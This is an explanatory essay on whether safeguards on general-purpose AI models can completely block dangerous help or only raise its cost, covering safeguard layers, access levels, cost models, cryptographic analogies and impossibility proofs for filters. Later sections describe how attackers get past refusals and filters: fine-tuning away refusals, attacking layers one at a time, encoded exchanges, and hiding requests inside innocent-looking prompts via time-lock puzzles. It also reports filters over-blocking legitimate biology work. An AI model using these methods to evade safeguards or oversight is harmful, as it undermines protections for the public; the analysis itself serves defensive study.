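# Can a general-purpose AI model be completely prevented from giving dangerous help, or can safeguards only raise the cost?

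## General-purpose models and the places where a restriction can be put

A general-purpose model is an AI model trained on broad data that can do many kinds of tasks, including ones its developer never planned for. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are the best-known families. The same model can translate a letter, explain a chemical reaction and write a working program. Some of this help is dangerous, since it could bring a novice closer to building a biological weapon or help a criminal gang break into a hospital's network. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving certain kinds of help. A safeguard can be inside the model or around it.

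Whether a safeguard can block a kind of help completely, or only make it harder and more expensive to get, depends largely on where the safeguard is placed and how much of the model an attacker can reach.

### How broad training produces many abilities at once

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material. A language model predicts how each text continues, and when a prediction is poor, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next one slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading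 system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

To predict the next line of a computer program well, a model needs weights that capture something of how programs work. The same is true of chemistry textbooks, legal contracts and repair manuals. Engineers don't write separate parts for chemistry or programming into the weights, and whatever the weights capture is available for any task that draws on it. Abilities are therefore not tied to a particular purpose. For example, a server's owner and an attacker can use the same program to check the server for weak passwords.

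Beneficial and harmful uses are harder to tell apart in biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses both examples to explain the difficulty, and adds that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. A dual-use request is one whose answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Such requests cause much of the trouble with safeguards, because often nothing in the wording distinguishes the vaccine researcher from the attacker.

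After pre-training, the developer refines the model with smaller and more carefully chosen material, a stage called post-training. Much of this is fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a small set of examples. The developer then builds the model into a product. GPT-5, for instance, was a model, while ChatGPT is a system that gives users a chat window to several models, adds web access, and screens inputs and outputs. The difference matters because some safeguards are part of the weights and are copied along with them, while others exist only in the product.

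### What a model can do and what it will do

A model's capability is what it can produce under favourable conditions, while "willingness" is shorthand for how often it complies when someone asks. The two can easily differ, and developers now measure them separately. In its tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave tasks from a harmful influence campaign to a "helpful-only" version, which it had not trained to refuse. That version fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would need. The finished model refused the tasks, so testing it alone would not have shown Anthropic what the model was capable of.

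The same gap can also result from a product decision. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of a single model. Fable 5 is available to the general public and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic first offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) similarly notes that its hacking scores for the model GPT-6 Astra reflect Daybreak Blue, a restricted programme for defenders, and not the default product. Readers who assume that any customer can get the performance behind such a score will overestimate the product. It is also a mistake, and probably a more dangerous one, to conclude from the product's refusal that the model lacks the ability.

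If the ability is still in the weights, an attacker may get round a refusal. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it was supposed to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works for most requests in a field. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, concedes in its report on safeguards that current safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities intact.

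### Six places for a safeguard

As a harmless example, suppose a developer wants its model never to help anyone bake sourdough bread, and a user types, "How do I make a sourdough loaf at home?"

The earliest place to put a restriction is the training data. In data filtering, the developer removes unwanted material before the model learns from it, for example by deleting every document that contains certain keywords or by having a smaller AI model sort the collection. To filter out sourdough, the developer could easily remove cookbooks and baking blogs, but wild yeast also appears in brewing manuals, school biology texts and novels, in dozens of languages. If the filter is too narrow, the model may piece the method together from what remains; the Frontier Model Forum warns that dangerous abilities can emerge from combinations of harmless-looking material. If it is too broad, the model becomes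 useless to brewers as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering works better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. When filtering works, the model gives a vague or wrong recipe instead of refusing.

If a model has already been trained on dangerous material, the developer can try unlearning, which changes the trained weights so that the model no longer shows certain knowledge. To the user, the effect looks much like that of data filtering. It is disputed whether unlearning removes the knowledge or only hides it, and further training sometimes brings it back.

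If a developer wants a model to withhold a sourdough recipe, refusal training changes the model's responses but leaves the recipe in the model. The developer collects questions about sourdough, pairs each with a polite refusal and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. It can also have people, or another AI model following written principles, score the model's answers, and then train the model towards the answers that score well. This training can cause over-refusal, where the model also refuses questions about pizza dough. Developers can vary what the model refuses for different users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests when an account looks high-risk.

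A filter is a program outside the model that inspects prompts or answers and blocks some of them. It doesn't change the model's weights. An input filter might stop the sourdough question before it reaches the model, while an output filter reads the answer as it appears and can cut it off partway through. Most modern filters are themselves AI models. A variant called a probe needs less computation and checks for telltale patterns in the main model's internal calculations.

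Widening a filter to catch more dangerous questions also blocks more harmless ones. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless, and passed them to a less capable model. In August 2026 it retrained the filter on more detailed rules, which cut these biology diversions by about 85 per cent in its own tests. The retrained filter still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

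Sometimes a company other than the model's developer runs the filter. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues the controls that providers offer, lists a filter for child abuse images that Google applies to Anthropic's models on its own cloud platform. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents supports checks on inputs, outputs and tools, but the business that builds the application has to write the rules. A request can therefore pass through filters run by two or three companies, or through an application whose builder added no checks.

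An agent is a model with tools that let it search the web, run code, send messages or operate other software. Restricting those tools limits what the model can reach and change outside the conversation. In the sourdough case, an unrestricted agent could look up a recipe, order flour and switch on a connected oven. The developer can confine it to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with little or no network access, or require a person to approve certain steps. Tools also affect what a model is capable of. OpenAI describes Astra as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access". Web search can also return the information that data filtering removed, so switching on a search tool can undo much of the work of deleting every cookbook from the training data.

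The remaining place for a restriction is access, where the provider decides who may use the model and which version they get. If sourdough were a restricted subject, professional bakers could apply, prove who they are and receive a model that discusses it freely. This is common practice for serious subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page directs security teams to a Cyber Verification Program and life scientists to a separate program for their field. Providers can also release a model to a few trusted partners before everyone else, and can close the accounts of people they catch misusing it.

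These measures apply to a request in a different order from the one in which developers build them. The user logs in and gets the general version, since nothing on file connects them to a bakery. The input filter then checks the question, and it might let through a request for "bread raised without shop yeast". Refusal training makes the model likely, but not certain, to refuse. If the model answers, it can draw only on what data filtering and unlearning have left in the weights and on whatever the permitted tools bring in. The output filter then checks the draft, and a finished recipe is often easier to recognise than an oblique question. A review of the logs may still turn up the exchange days later, and the user may then lose the account.

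Engineers call this stacking of measures defence-in-depth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, compare it to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but something that slips through one will probably hit the next. A second layer adds less protection if it has the same weaknesses as the first. For example, an odd phrasing that fools the input filter may well fool the refusal training too. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which attackers got through several layers by designing an attack for each.

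### Three levels of access

How many of these layers an attacker faces depends on how the developer releases the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes release options ranging from models that no outsider can access to models published with all their code and data. Three levels of access cover most of what matters for misuse.

At the lowest level of access, the attacker can only send prompts and read the answers. The model is hosted, meaning it runs only on its provider's computers and people reach it through an app or a programming interface. Every attempt passes through the provider's systems, which may record it.

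Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, so that a law firm, for example, can adapt it to its own drafting style. The report gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of such a model. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the customer then uses the altered copy. The weights stay on the provider's computers, but an attacker with this level of access can change them indirectly and can try to train away the model's refusals. The provider defends against this by screening the uploaded examples and testing the model before and after training.

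The highest level of access is holding the weights. Anyone can get it with an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download, run and alter. Weights can also be stolen, although the report identified no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own or rented machines and decide what other software runs with it. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview from the time of GPT-4, notes that users can often switch off a downloaded model's filters by changing a few lines of code. A release also cannot be undone, because a hosting site can deter casual misusers by taking a model down but cannot remove the copies that people have already made.

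| Where the safeguard sits | Attacker sends prompts | Attacker fine-tunes through the provider | Attacker holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | In force | In force, but the attacker can supply some of the missing material | In force, but the attacker can supply as much as time and money allow |
| Trained weights (unlearning) | In force | Further training may reverse it | Further training may reverse it |
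| Refusal training | In force | Further training may weaken it | Further training can remove it |
| Filters | In force | In force; the provider can screen the uploaded examples too | Absent, unless the attacker chooses to run them |
| Limits on tools | In force for tools the provider runs | In force for tools the provider runs | The attacker sets them |
| Control of access | In force | In force; the provider can restrict who may fine-tune | Over, once the weights are out |

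Someone who downloads a model can run it without a login, an outside filter or a log of their use. The only remaining safeguards are in the weights, and the person can try to remove those by retraining the model in private, as often as their patience and computing power allow.

The levels are not independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model, without a provider watching, to find weaknesses that similar hosted models share. An attacker who can only send prompts to a hosted model may therefore use an attack already tested on an open-weight one.

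## What a complete restriction would be, and how it differs from a raised cost

How well a safeguard holds depends on the attacker's access, skill and motive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users of open-weight models lack the skill or the incentive to remove the safeguards. So whether a restriction is complete depends on which attacker it has to stop. The attacker's alternatives also matter, since people who fail to get help from one model can look for it elsewhere.

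### Circumvention cost and the outside option

A working definition needs two quantities. The circumvention cost, K, is the least that an attacker with a given level of access must expect to spend to get the restricted help from the model. It includes money, time, the skill the attacker has to learn or hire, and the risk of arrest. The outside option is the cheapest way to get the same help without this model, for example from another model, from an expert or by training a model of one's own. Call its cost K₀. An attacker who can compare the two takes the cheaper route, so the barrier is

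min(K, K₀).

A complete restriction is a safeguard that no attacker of a stated kind can get past, however large the cost K they are willing to bear. Such a restriction is absolute. A weaker standard is often enough. If K is finite but at least as large as K₀, the cost of the attacker's outside option, the attacker gains nothing by going after the model, and the restriction is complete relative to that option. If K is below K₀, the safeguard has only raised the cost, and the model is still the attacker's least costly source of help.

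Suppose a criminal could hire a corrupt specialist for $20,000, including the cost of the risk. That figure and the figures for K in this table are invented.

| Circumvention cost K | Barrier if K₀ is $20,000 | Kind of restriction |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | Raised cost |
| $15,000 | $15,000 | Raised cost |
| $1 million | $20,000 | Complete relative to the outside option |
| No finite sum is enough | $20,000 | Absolute |

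The last two rows give the same protection. Once K reaches K₀, making the safeguard ten times stronger doesn't affect this criminal, who has already gone to the specialist. From then on, the only way to raise the barrier is to make specialists harder to hire.

The relative standard is awkward because K₀ depends largely on what other developers do. If a competitor releases a model that gives the same help to anyone with $50, K₀ falls to $50 and the $15,000 safeguard becomes complete relative to the outside option, even though the safeguard hasn't improved and the public is less safe. Two careless developers could each correctly say that their own model adds nothing because the other's is available. Comparing K with K₀ shows whether a particular model makes the attacker's job easier, but not how hard that job is, which depends on the size of the barrier itself.

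For many kinds of help, open-weight models probably set K₀ already. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to expect well-funded attackers to go without AI. At best, he thinks, they can be limited to open-weight models, which means supplying their own computers and accepting results slightly behind the frontier. That is a low barrier for a criminal organisation, though perhaps not for a bored teenager. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, shows that safeguards can be worth including even if skilled users can remove them, provided that, other effects being equal, the opportunistic misuse they deter outweighs the friction they add to defenders' work.

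The nearest precedent for K and K₀ in AI safety is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which measures both in time. The paper describes how a hypothetical developer might argue that its safeguards keep risk acceptably low. It considers an attacker with less than $30,000 and little or no relevant experience, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. To estimate how much the safeguards would slow down such a person, the developer gives a set of harmful requests to a red team, a group it pays to attack its own product, and records how many requests each member gets answered after a given number of hours. If the product would have banned a member's account, the developer adds the time needed to get a new one.

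The result is a curve, which a single figure for K simplifies. Ten hours might get an attacker two useful answers, and a hundred hours might get thirty. The developer then estimates how much time novices would need to cause harm without the assistant and how much time they are willing to spend. It uses these estimates to work out how much risk the assistant adds.

As Clymer and colleagues point out, a safeguard can be judged without an elaborate model if jailbreaking generally takes longer than the time the answers would save. Say a project takes 300 hours without the assistant and 200 hours with an unrestricted one. If evading the safeguards takes J hours, the attacker compares K = J + 200 with K₀ = 300. Any safeguard that takes more than 100 hours to evade removes the reason to use the assistant. The calculation changes if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, because the attacker spends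 those hours only once and the jailbreak then works for most later requests. It changes again if someone else has already posted one online.

### Ciphers, passwords and safes

The distinction between a barrier that can't be broken and one that only takes a lot of effort to break long predates AI. In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon gave an exact definition of perfect secrecy. A cipher has it if an eavesdropper who intercepts the coded message learns nothing about the original. In symbols, P(M | E) = P(M), meaning that the probability of each possible message M is the same after the eavesdropper sees the coded text E as it was before.

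The one-time pad achieves a complete restriction. The sender combines each letter of the message with a letter from a random key that is as long as the message, and never uses that key again. Six letters of coded text could then equally well stand for ATTACK or DEFEND, because for each word there is a key that produces them. More computing power doesn't help, because nothing in the coded text favours one word over the other. The restriction is absolute against anyone who only intercepts messages, but it doesn't stop someone who gets the key, for example by bribing a clerk. The method is also inconvenient, because both sides need a secret key as long as everything they will ever send, and they have to exchange it safely beforehand.

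Practical ciphers use a short key many times. Given enough coded text, usually only one key produces a sensible message, and an eavesdropper can in principle find it by trying them all. Only the amount of work this takes protects the message, so strictly speaking, a longer key just raises the cost of reading it. But each extra bit doubles the number of keys while adding very little work for legitimate users. A machine that tests a trillion keys a second would try every 56-bit key in 20 hours, but would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

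This arithmetic assumes that the attacker has no better method than trying every key. Shannon showed that this assumption can be badly wrong. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and trying them at a million a second would take trillions of years. Yet puzzle enthusiasts solve these ciphers by hand, by counting which letters are most common. K is the cost of the easiest method that works, including methods nobody has thought of yet. A successful attack therefore sets an upper limit on K, but a failed attack proves very little. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use have no shortcut. People trust them because experts have searched for one for decades without success.

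The same caution applies to prices for breaking AI safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak from the price of each test query and how common working jailbreaks are in a pool of candidates. An attacker with a better idea than any in the pool might pay less.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the work factor principle, which is to compare the cost of getting round a security mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker. Its example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone who types guesses at a terminal, taking five seconds for each, needs up to 26 days to try them all. A computer that can try a million a second needs less than half a second. Whether the password is adequate therefore depends on the attacker's resources.

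Saltzer and Schroeder listed their own principle among those that apply only imperfectly to computers, because many protection mechanisms have no set of keys that an attacker could try one by one. The attacker instead has to wait for a hardware fault or search for a programmer's mistake, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Refusal training and filters have the same problem, because an attacker searches for a phrasing that the developer didn't anticipate, and no formula predicts how long the search will take.

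Safe makers claim less than cryptographers do, and rate their products by how many minutes they resist attack. A TL-15 safe resists common hand tools, drills and pressure devices for 15 minutes, and a TL-30 safe for 30. The DoD Lock Program's *Handy Matrix for Material Storage Requirements for Classified Information and AA&E*, a US military guide, lists a TL-15 safe for cash between $7,500 and $50,000, and a TL-30 safe or a vault for larger sums. Fifteen minutes may be enough if a guard comes past every ten.

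A security cabinet can have different ratings for different kinds of break-in. According to the DoD Lock Program's *Security Filing Cabinets*, a Class 5 cabinet resists surreptitious entry, which leaves no trace, for 20 hours of one person's work. It resists covert entry, which leaves traces that only an inspector would find, for at least 30 minutes, and forced entry for at least 10 minutes. Class 6 cabinets have no requirement for forced entry, so a thief can smash one open, but the owner will know. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the same idea with an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, and note that a record of a break-in can sometimes replace stronger protection. For example, a company that learns a rival has stolen its plan can change the plan. The logs and account reviews of a hosted model similarly add risk to K, but they add nothing to K for an attacker who runs a downloaded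 model at home.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, applies this tradition to AI. In ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, Ben Hayum writes that effective security doesn't make attacks impossible, but makes them difficult, expensive or risky enough that adversaries give up or fail. This is an accurate description of most security, but it fits both the 15-minute safe, which only delays a burglar, and the 128-bit cipher, which is unbreakable in practice. Saying that a safeguard "only raises the cost" therefore tells us almost nothing unless we also know how high the cost is and how fast it grows as the defender puts in more effort. The cost may also fall after launch, as attackers' tools improve.

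AI safeguards differ most from ciphers in how the attacker's cost grows as defences are added. A calculation by ARI helps to show why. If five layers of defence each block 90 per cent of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 100,000 gets through. An attacker whose automated attempts cost one cent each would then spend about $1,000 on average to get one through. If the layers still failed independently, a sixth would raise this to $10,000 and a seventh to $100,000, so each added layer would multiply the attacker's cost, as lengthening a cipher's key does.

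If the attacker can instead work on each layer separately and keep what has already succeeded, ten attempts per layer are enough on average, for a total of 50 attempts and 50 cents. A sixth layer adds ten cents. Shannon considered this the crucial weakness of most ciphers of his day. If an attacker can check a guess at part of the key, a search through 4 × 10²⁶ keys can shrink to about 130 trials. Real safeguards probably fall somewhere between the two extremes. Bengio and colleagues cite attacks in which researchers designed a separate attack for each layer, which suggests that developers can't simply assume attackers will have to beat every layer at once.

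### Restrictions that are complete, and what they give up

Absolute restrictions on AI models are possible, and some are easy to build. Any proof that filters can never be complete has to rule out these cases by assumption, usually by requiring the model to be useful in some general way. For each absolute restriction, it is therefore worth asking what usefulness the developer gave up.

A chess engine takes a position on the board and returns a move. Someone who asks it for malware will get a move or an error message, however much they spend. Having the engine's weights doesn't help much either, because turning them into something that writes programs would amount to training a new model, which anyone can attempt without the engine. Rescorla draws the same contrast between general-purpose models and older ones built for a single task, such as a classifier that returns "weapon" or "non-weapon".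 When a job is narrow, as it is for people who only want to play chess, a narrow tool can provide a complete restriction without leaving out anything its users need.

At the other extreme is a model that refuses everything. It completely restricts anyone who can only send prompts, but it is also useless. Two such products can behave identically even if one is a three-line program that prints "No" and the other is a highly capable model that its developer has trained to refuse every request. The program has no capabilities to recover, but anyone who gets hold of the model's weights can try to train the refusals away, and K for that person is finite, perhaps quite low.

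A more practical version is a model limited to pre-approved answers. For example, a bank's staff could write 1,000 replies and have its assistant choose only among them. No prompt could make the assistant write anything else. If the staff checked the replies properly, a customer couldn't extract a dangerous recipe the way they could from an open-ended chatbot. But the assistant also couldn't answer questions the staff hadn't foreseen, or tailor an answer to a customer's own case. That is tolerable for questions about opening hours and lost cards, but for medical research or programming it removes most of the reason to use a general-purpose model.

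Even when restricted to 1,000 approved replies, a powerful model could in principle leak dangerous information a little at a time, because each choice of reply can carry almost ten bits. The restriction therefore doesn't meet Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of complete isolation, which requires that no information or control can flow between compartments. A simple keyword matcher would prevent the leak because it contains no dangerous information, but it would answer fewer of the customers' questions correctly.

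A model that its developer never releases seems to be the safest case, because outsiders can't prompt it and so can't jailbreak it. They could still steal the weights or corrupt an employee, so K becomes the cost of doing that. Rescorla notes that any model on an internet-connected system is open to ordinary cyberattack. The restriction becomes absolute only if the developer deletes every copy, and then nobody can use the model. If the developer keeps a copy, it can still use the model internally, but the public loses all of the model's benefits.

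The alternatives to a model also keep changing while it is withheld. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats withholding as a delay during which attackers and defenders both look for substitutes, though one group may find them faster. In one of its numerical examples, defenders find substitutes much sooner, so releasing the model would add about 3.7 times as much capability to the adversary as to the defender. With other numbers, release can add more to the defender. The benefit of withholding depends on who is waiting for the model and what else they can get in the meantime.

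Facts found in any library are the opposite case from the unreleased model. If someone can learn a fact from textbooks in an afternoon, K₀ is an afternoon. A safeguard that takes a week to evade is then complete relative to the outside option, but the barrier is still an afternoon. The developer has denied students and nurses a convenient answer, while a determined attacker only has to go to a library.

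Some company policies set their thresholds relative to K₀. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose threshold for dangerous capability is "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", but criticises the developer for not specifying how much uplift counts as material.

K₀ depends on what counts as the same help. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns "expert-level, interactive instruction", which a library doesn't offer, since a reader can't show a book a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. A novice may also need weeks to find the right books. K₀ can be an afternoon for any single fact and a year's salary for a patient expert who puts the facts in order. A developer that measures K₀ only for single facts will conclude too easily that its model adds nothing.

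## What the impossibility proofs about filters show

A filter that blocks everything stops all dangerous help but makes the model useless, so researchers have tried to prove only that no filter can stop all dangerous help and still leave a general-purpose model useful. Of the three main arguments, one starts from questions that no computer program can always answer, another from secret codes, and the third from the fact that a filter usually has much less computing power than the model it protects. The mathematics is sound in all three, but some of the premises fit real systems better than others.

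### Questions that no program can always answer

In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could use it to build a second program that checks whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite, so the first program's answer about it would be wrong. Computer scientists call this the halting problem, and they call a question undecidable if no single procedure answers every case correctly.

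A filter for malicious programs faces the same obstacle. Suppose a command that deletes a hospital's records is added to the end of a harmless program P. The combined program does harm only if P finishes running, so a filter that classified every such program correctly would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies the theorem to language models. Because these models can write programs, no filter can correctly determine for every output whether the behaviour it describes is permitted.

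Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, turned this into an exact condition. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden strings (finite sequences of characters). An exact filter blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce every string, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning some procedure can always determine whether a string is forbidden. If the policy is undecidable, every filter wrongly blocks or passes infinitely many strings, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

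If a procedure can decide the policy, the developer can use it as the filter. Conversely, suppose an exact filter exists, and pick any string. Since the model can produce every string, a program can find a prompt that leads to this one by trying all combinations of prompts and random choices in order. The program then gives the prompt and the string to the filter, which classifies them correctly by assumption. Together, the search and the filter form a procedure that decides the policy.

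If the policy is undecidable, any filter makes infinitely many mistakes, so a developer can never patch them all. If a filter made only finitely many, a programmer could list them and reverse the filter's decision on each. The corrected filter would be exact, which the first part of the theorem rules out. The limit also applies to filters that are themselves AI models. Adding randomness doesn't help, because any filter that decides partly by chance has some output that it misclassifies at least half the time.

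Whether an exact filter is possible depends on what the policy forbids. These examples assume a model that can produce every string.

| What the policy forbids | Exact filter? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text that contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | A program can search for each phrase |
| Programs that delete a file within 1,000 steps | Yes | A simulator can run each program for 1,000 steps |
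| Programs that ever delete a file | No | The filter would solve the halting problem |
| False statements of arithmetic | No | By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no procedure can list all the true ones |

Real models stop at a maximum length, so they don't meet the theorem's assumption that a model can produce every string. Their possible outputs are finite in number, and a table with the correct verdict for each one would be an exact filter. But nobody could build that table, because there are about 10¹⁴³¹ different texts of 1,000 characters using only 26 letters and a space. Amer and colleagues add that if the policy is undecidable, no single method can produce the right filter for every length limit, though the filter for one particular limit could still be available and even take little computation to run. Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real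 computers, whose memory is finite, and they base their practical case on how hard it has been to detect malware.

A short program can also be hard to judge. A few lines of code can search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers and delete files only if they find one. To classify that program correctly, a filter would have to settle the conjecture. Developers can avoid such cases by allowing only programs that are guaranteed to stop within a limit the filter can calculate from the code. The filter can then run each program in a simulator. This rule would exclude web servers and all other programs meant to run indefinitely.

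The theorem's other weakness is that it concerns the number of mistakes a filter makes, not how often they happen. A filter could misjudge infinitely many strings and still be right about almost everything a model writes in practice, and Amer and colleagues show that such a filter exists for every policy. Some finite set of outputs makes up all but a millionth of what the model produces. A filter that passes the permitted outputs in this set and blocks every other string never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a permitted one less than once in a million outputs. However, someone has to sort the set correctly, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do that for every set.

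Attackers, however, don't pick outputs at random, so a low average error rate is a poor measure of the risk of misuse. Suppose, using invented figures, that one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, that a tenth of attackers' attempts succeed, and that each success does at least $1 million of damage. The expected damage is then at least $10 per use, even if the filter is right 99.999 per cent of the time in ordinary traffic. The calculation would be the same if an exact filter for the policy were possible but nobody had built it, so for misuse, the success rate of attackers matters more than whether the policy is decidable.

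It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to dangerous help that isn't a program. Amer and colleagues extend it to messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but only if the recipient can carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say this "is not a theorem about persuasion". A person following laboratory instructions does not meet that condition. So the undecidability argument applies directly to malware but only loosely to help with a pathogen, where much of the difficulty is defining precisely what the policy forbids.

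### A broader claim based on Gödel's theorem

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a more sweeping proof by one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no fixed set of guardrails, however large, can withstand every possible prompt attack. If that followed from the mathematics, every filter would have a jailbreak, whether or not the filter was useful.

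The proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) does not establish this. It adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem and concerns statements of the form "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n". For infinitely many forbidden prompts x, such a statement is true. Suppose a checker could prove one of them for some very large n. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found that one, and print the prompt. The program would have to contain n, but writing n in binary takes only about log₂ n digits, so the program would be much shorter than n. This contradicts the statement whose proof it found. So there are true statements of this kind that the checker can never prove.

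But the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt has nothing to do with whether the prompt gets past a filter. A filter that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" blocks infinitely many prompts, even though, for most of them, no checker can prove how long the shortest such program is. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy therefore needs a further argument. His list of ways ambiguous language can confuse filters supports it as a forecast about today's systems, but doesn't prove it for all possible ones.

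### Private codes between a user and a model

Glukhov and colleagues' second theorem holds even when outputs have a maximum length. It starts from the reasonable assumption that a provider that forbids a text should also forbid giving an encrypted copy to anyone who can decrypt it, since that person learns the same thing from both.

Suppose a model can give only four answers, A, B, C and D, and the provider forbids only D. The user and the model may share a code that swaps the answers in a way the user can undo. The filter checks the answer without access to the code.

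| Code they may be using | Printed when the model means D | Answer the filter has to block |
|---|---|---|
| No code | D | D |
| Swap A and D | A | A |
| Swap B and D | B | B |
| Swap C and D | C | C |

Since a user might have any of these codes, the filter has to block all four answers. If the provider allows A anyway, a user with the first swap receives D, so by the same rule the provider has to permit D as well. The filter must therefore permit every answer or none. The theorem applies to any finite set of outputs because it is always possible to construct a code that swaps a forbidden output with a permitted one.

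There are 24 codes for rearranging four answers (A, B, C and D), and each answer is printed as A under exactly six of them. If all 24 codes are equally likely, a printed A gives the filter no information about the model's original answer, as with a one-time pad.

The theorem about codes is consistent with the earlier point that an exact filter always exists for a finite set of outputs because, as Amer and colleagues explain, the two results use different notions of a policy. Their policy either forbids a string or allows it, regardless of who receives it. In the theorem about codes, whether A is forbidden depends on what the recipient can decode, which a filter can't determine from the text alone.

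The theorem assumes that the model can apply any encoding the user describes without mistakes. Errors in applying encodings were a stronger objection in 2023 than they are now. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that year that language models often got arithmetic wrong, but expected tools for running code to fix this. *Position*, a revised version of the paper (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), included an encrypted exchange with GPT-4-turbo in which other models failed to recognise the unsafe answers as harmful.

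The assumption that users can choose any code is harder to defend. To choose a code that swaps a dangerous recipe with a particular harmless poem, the user would already have to know the recipe, and so wouldn't need the model. A practical code has to work on text the user hasn't seen. Ordinary encryption does this, but its output looks like gibberish. A provider could block every answer its filter can't decode, but this would also affect customers with a legitimate use for encrypted or compressed data.

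The proof also assumes that the filter doesn't know the code. A user has to tell the model which code to use, so a filter that reads both the prompt and the answer might learn it too. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their theorem strictly covers only filters on outputs. They point out that standard cryptography lets two parties agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper reads every message. But the model would have to do its share of the key calculation on the provider's computers, where a safeguard with enough access could observe it.

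The theorem shows that the text of an answer isn't always enough to determine what it will mean to its reader. A provider that wants to judge meaning needs other information, such as the prompt, the model's internal calculations or the user's history.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

An attacker who sends a request in code faces two practical problems. Encrypted text looks suspicious, and a filter may read the instructions for decoding it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, construct a case that avoids both problems. The request is hidden inside a prompt that reads like any other, and the filter can't uncover it in the time it has.

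The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, which keeps a message secret until someone has done a chosen amount of computation. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known version in 1996. The sender multiplies two large primes to get n, then publishes n and a starting number. To open the puzzle, a solver squares the starting number, divides by n and keeps the remainder, and repeats this on each result, for t rounds in total. Each round needs the result of the previous one, so a thousand computers working together are barely faster than one. The sender can get the answer much faster because they know the two primes.

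A small example shows how the shortcut works. Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so n is 77, and the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Squaring ten times is the same as raising 2 to the power 1,024. The sender multiplies 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, and a rule of number theory lets them replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4. They then only need to calculate 2⁴, which is 16. With numbers this small, a solver would soon notice that the sequence repeats. For large enough primes, there is no known practical shortcut for someone who doesn't know them, although nobody has proved that none exists.

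Ball and colleagues hide a puzzle in ordinary text by using the many arbitrary choices that most prompts involve, such as which of two equally natural words comes next. A program that writes innocent prompts can make these choices with random numbers. If it replaces those numbers with a puzzle that looks random, the prompts still look innocent. A model built for the purpose can recover the puzzle from the words, solve it and carry out the request inside.

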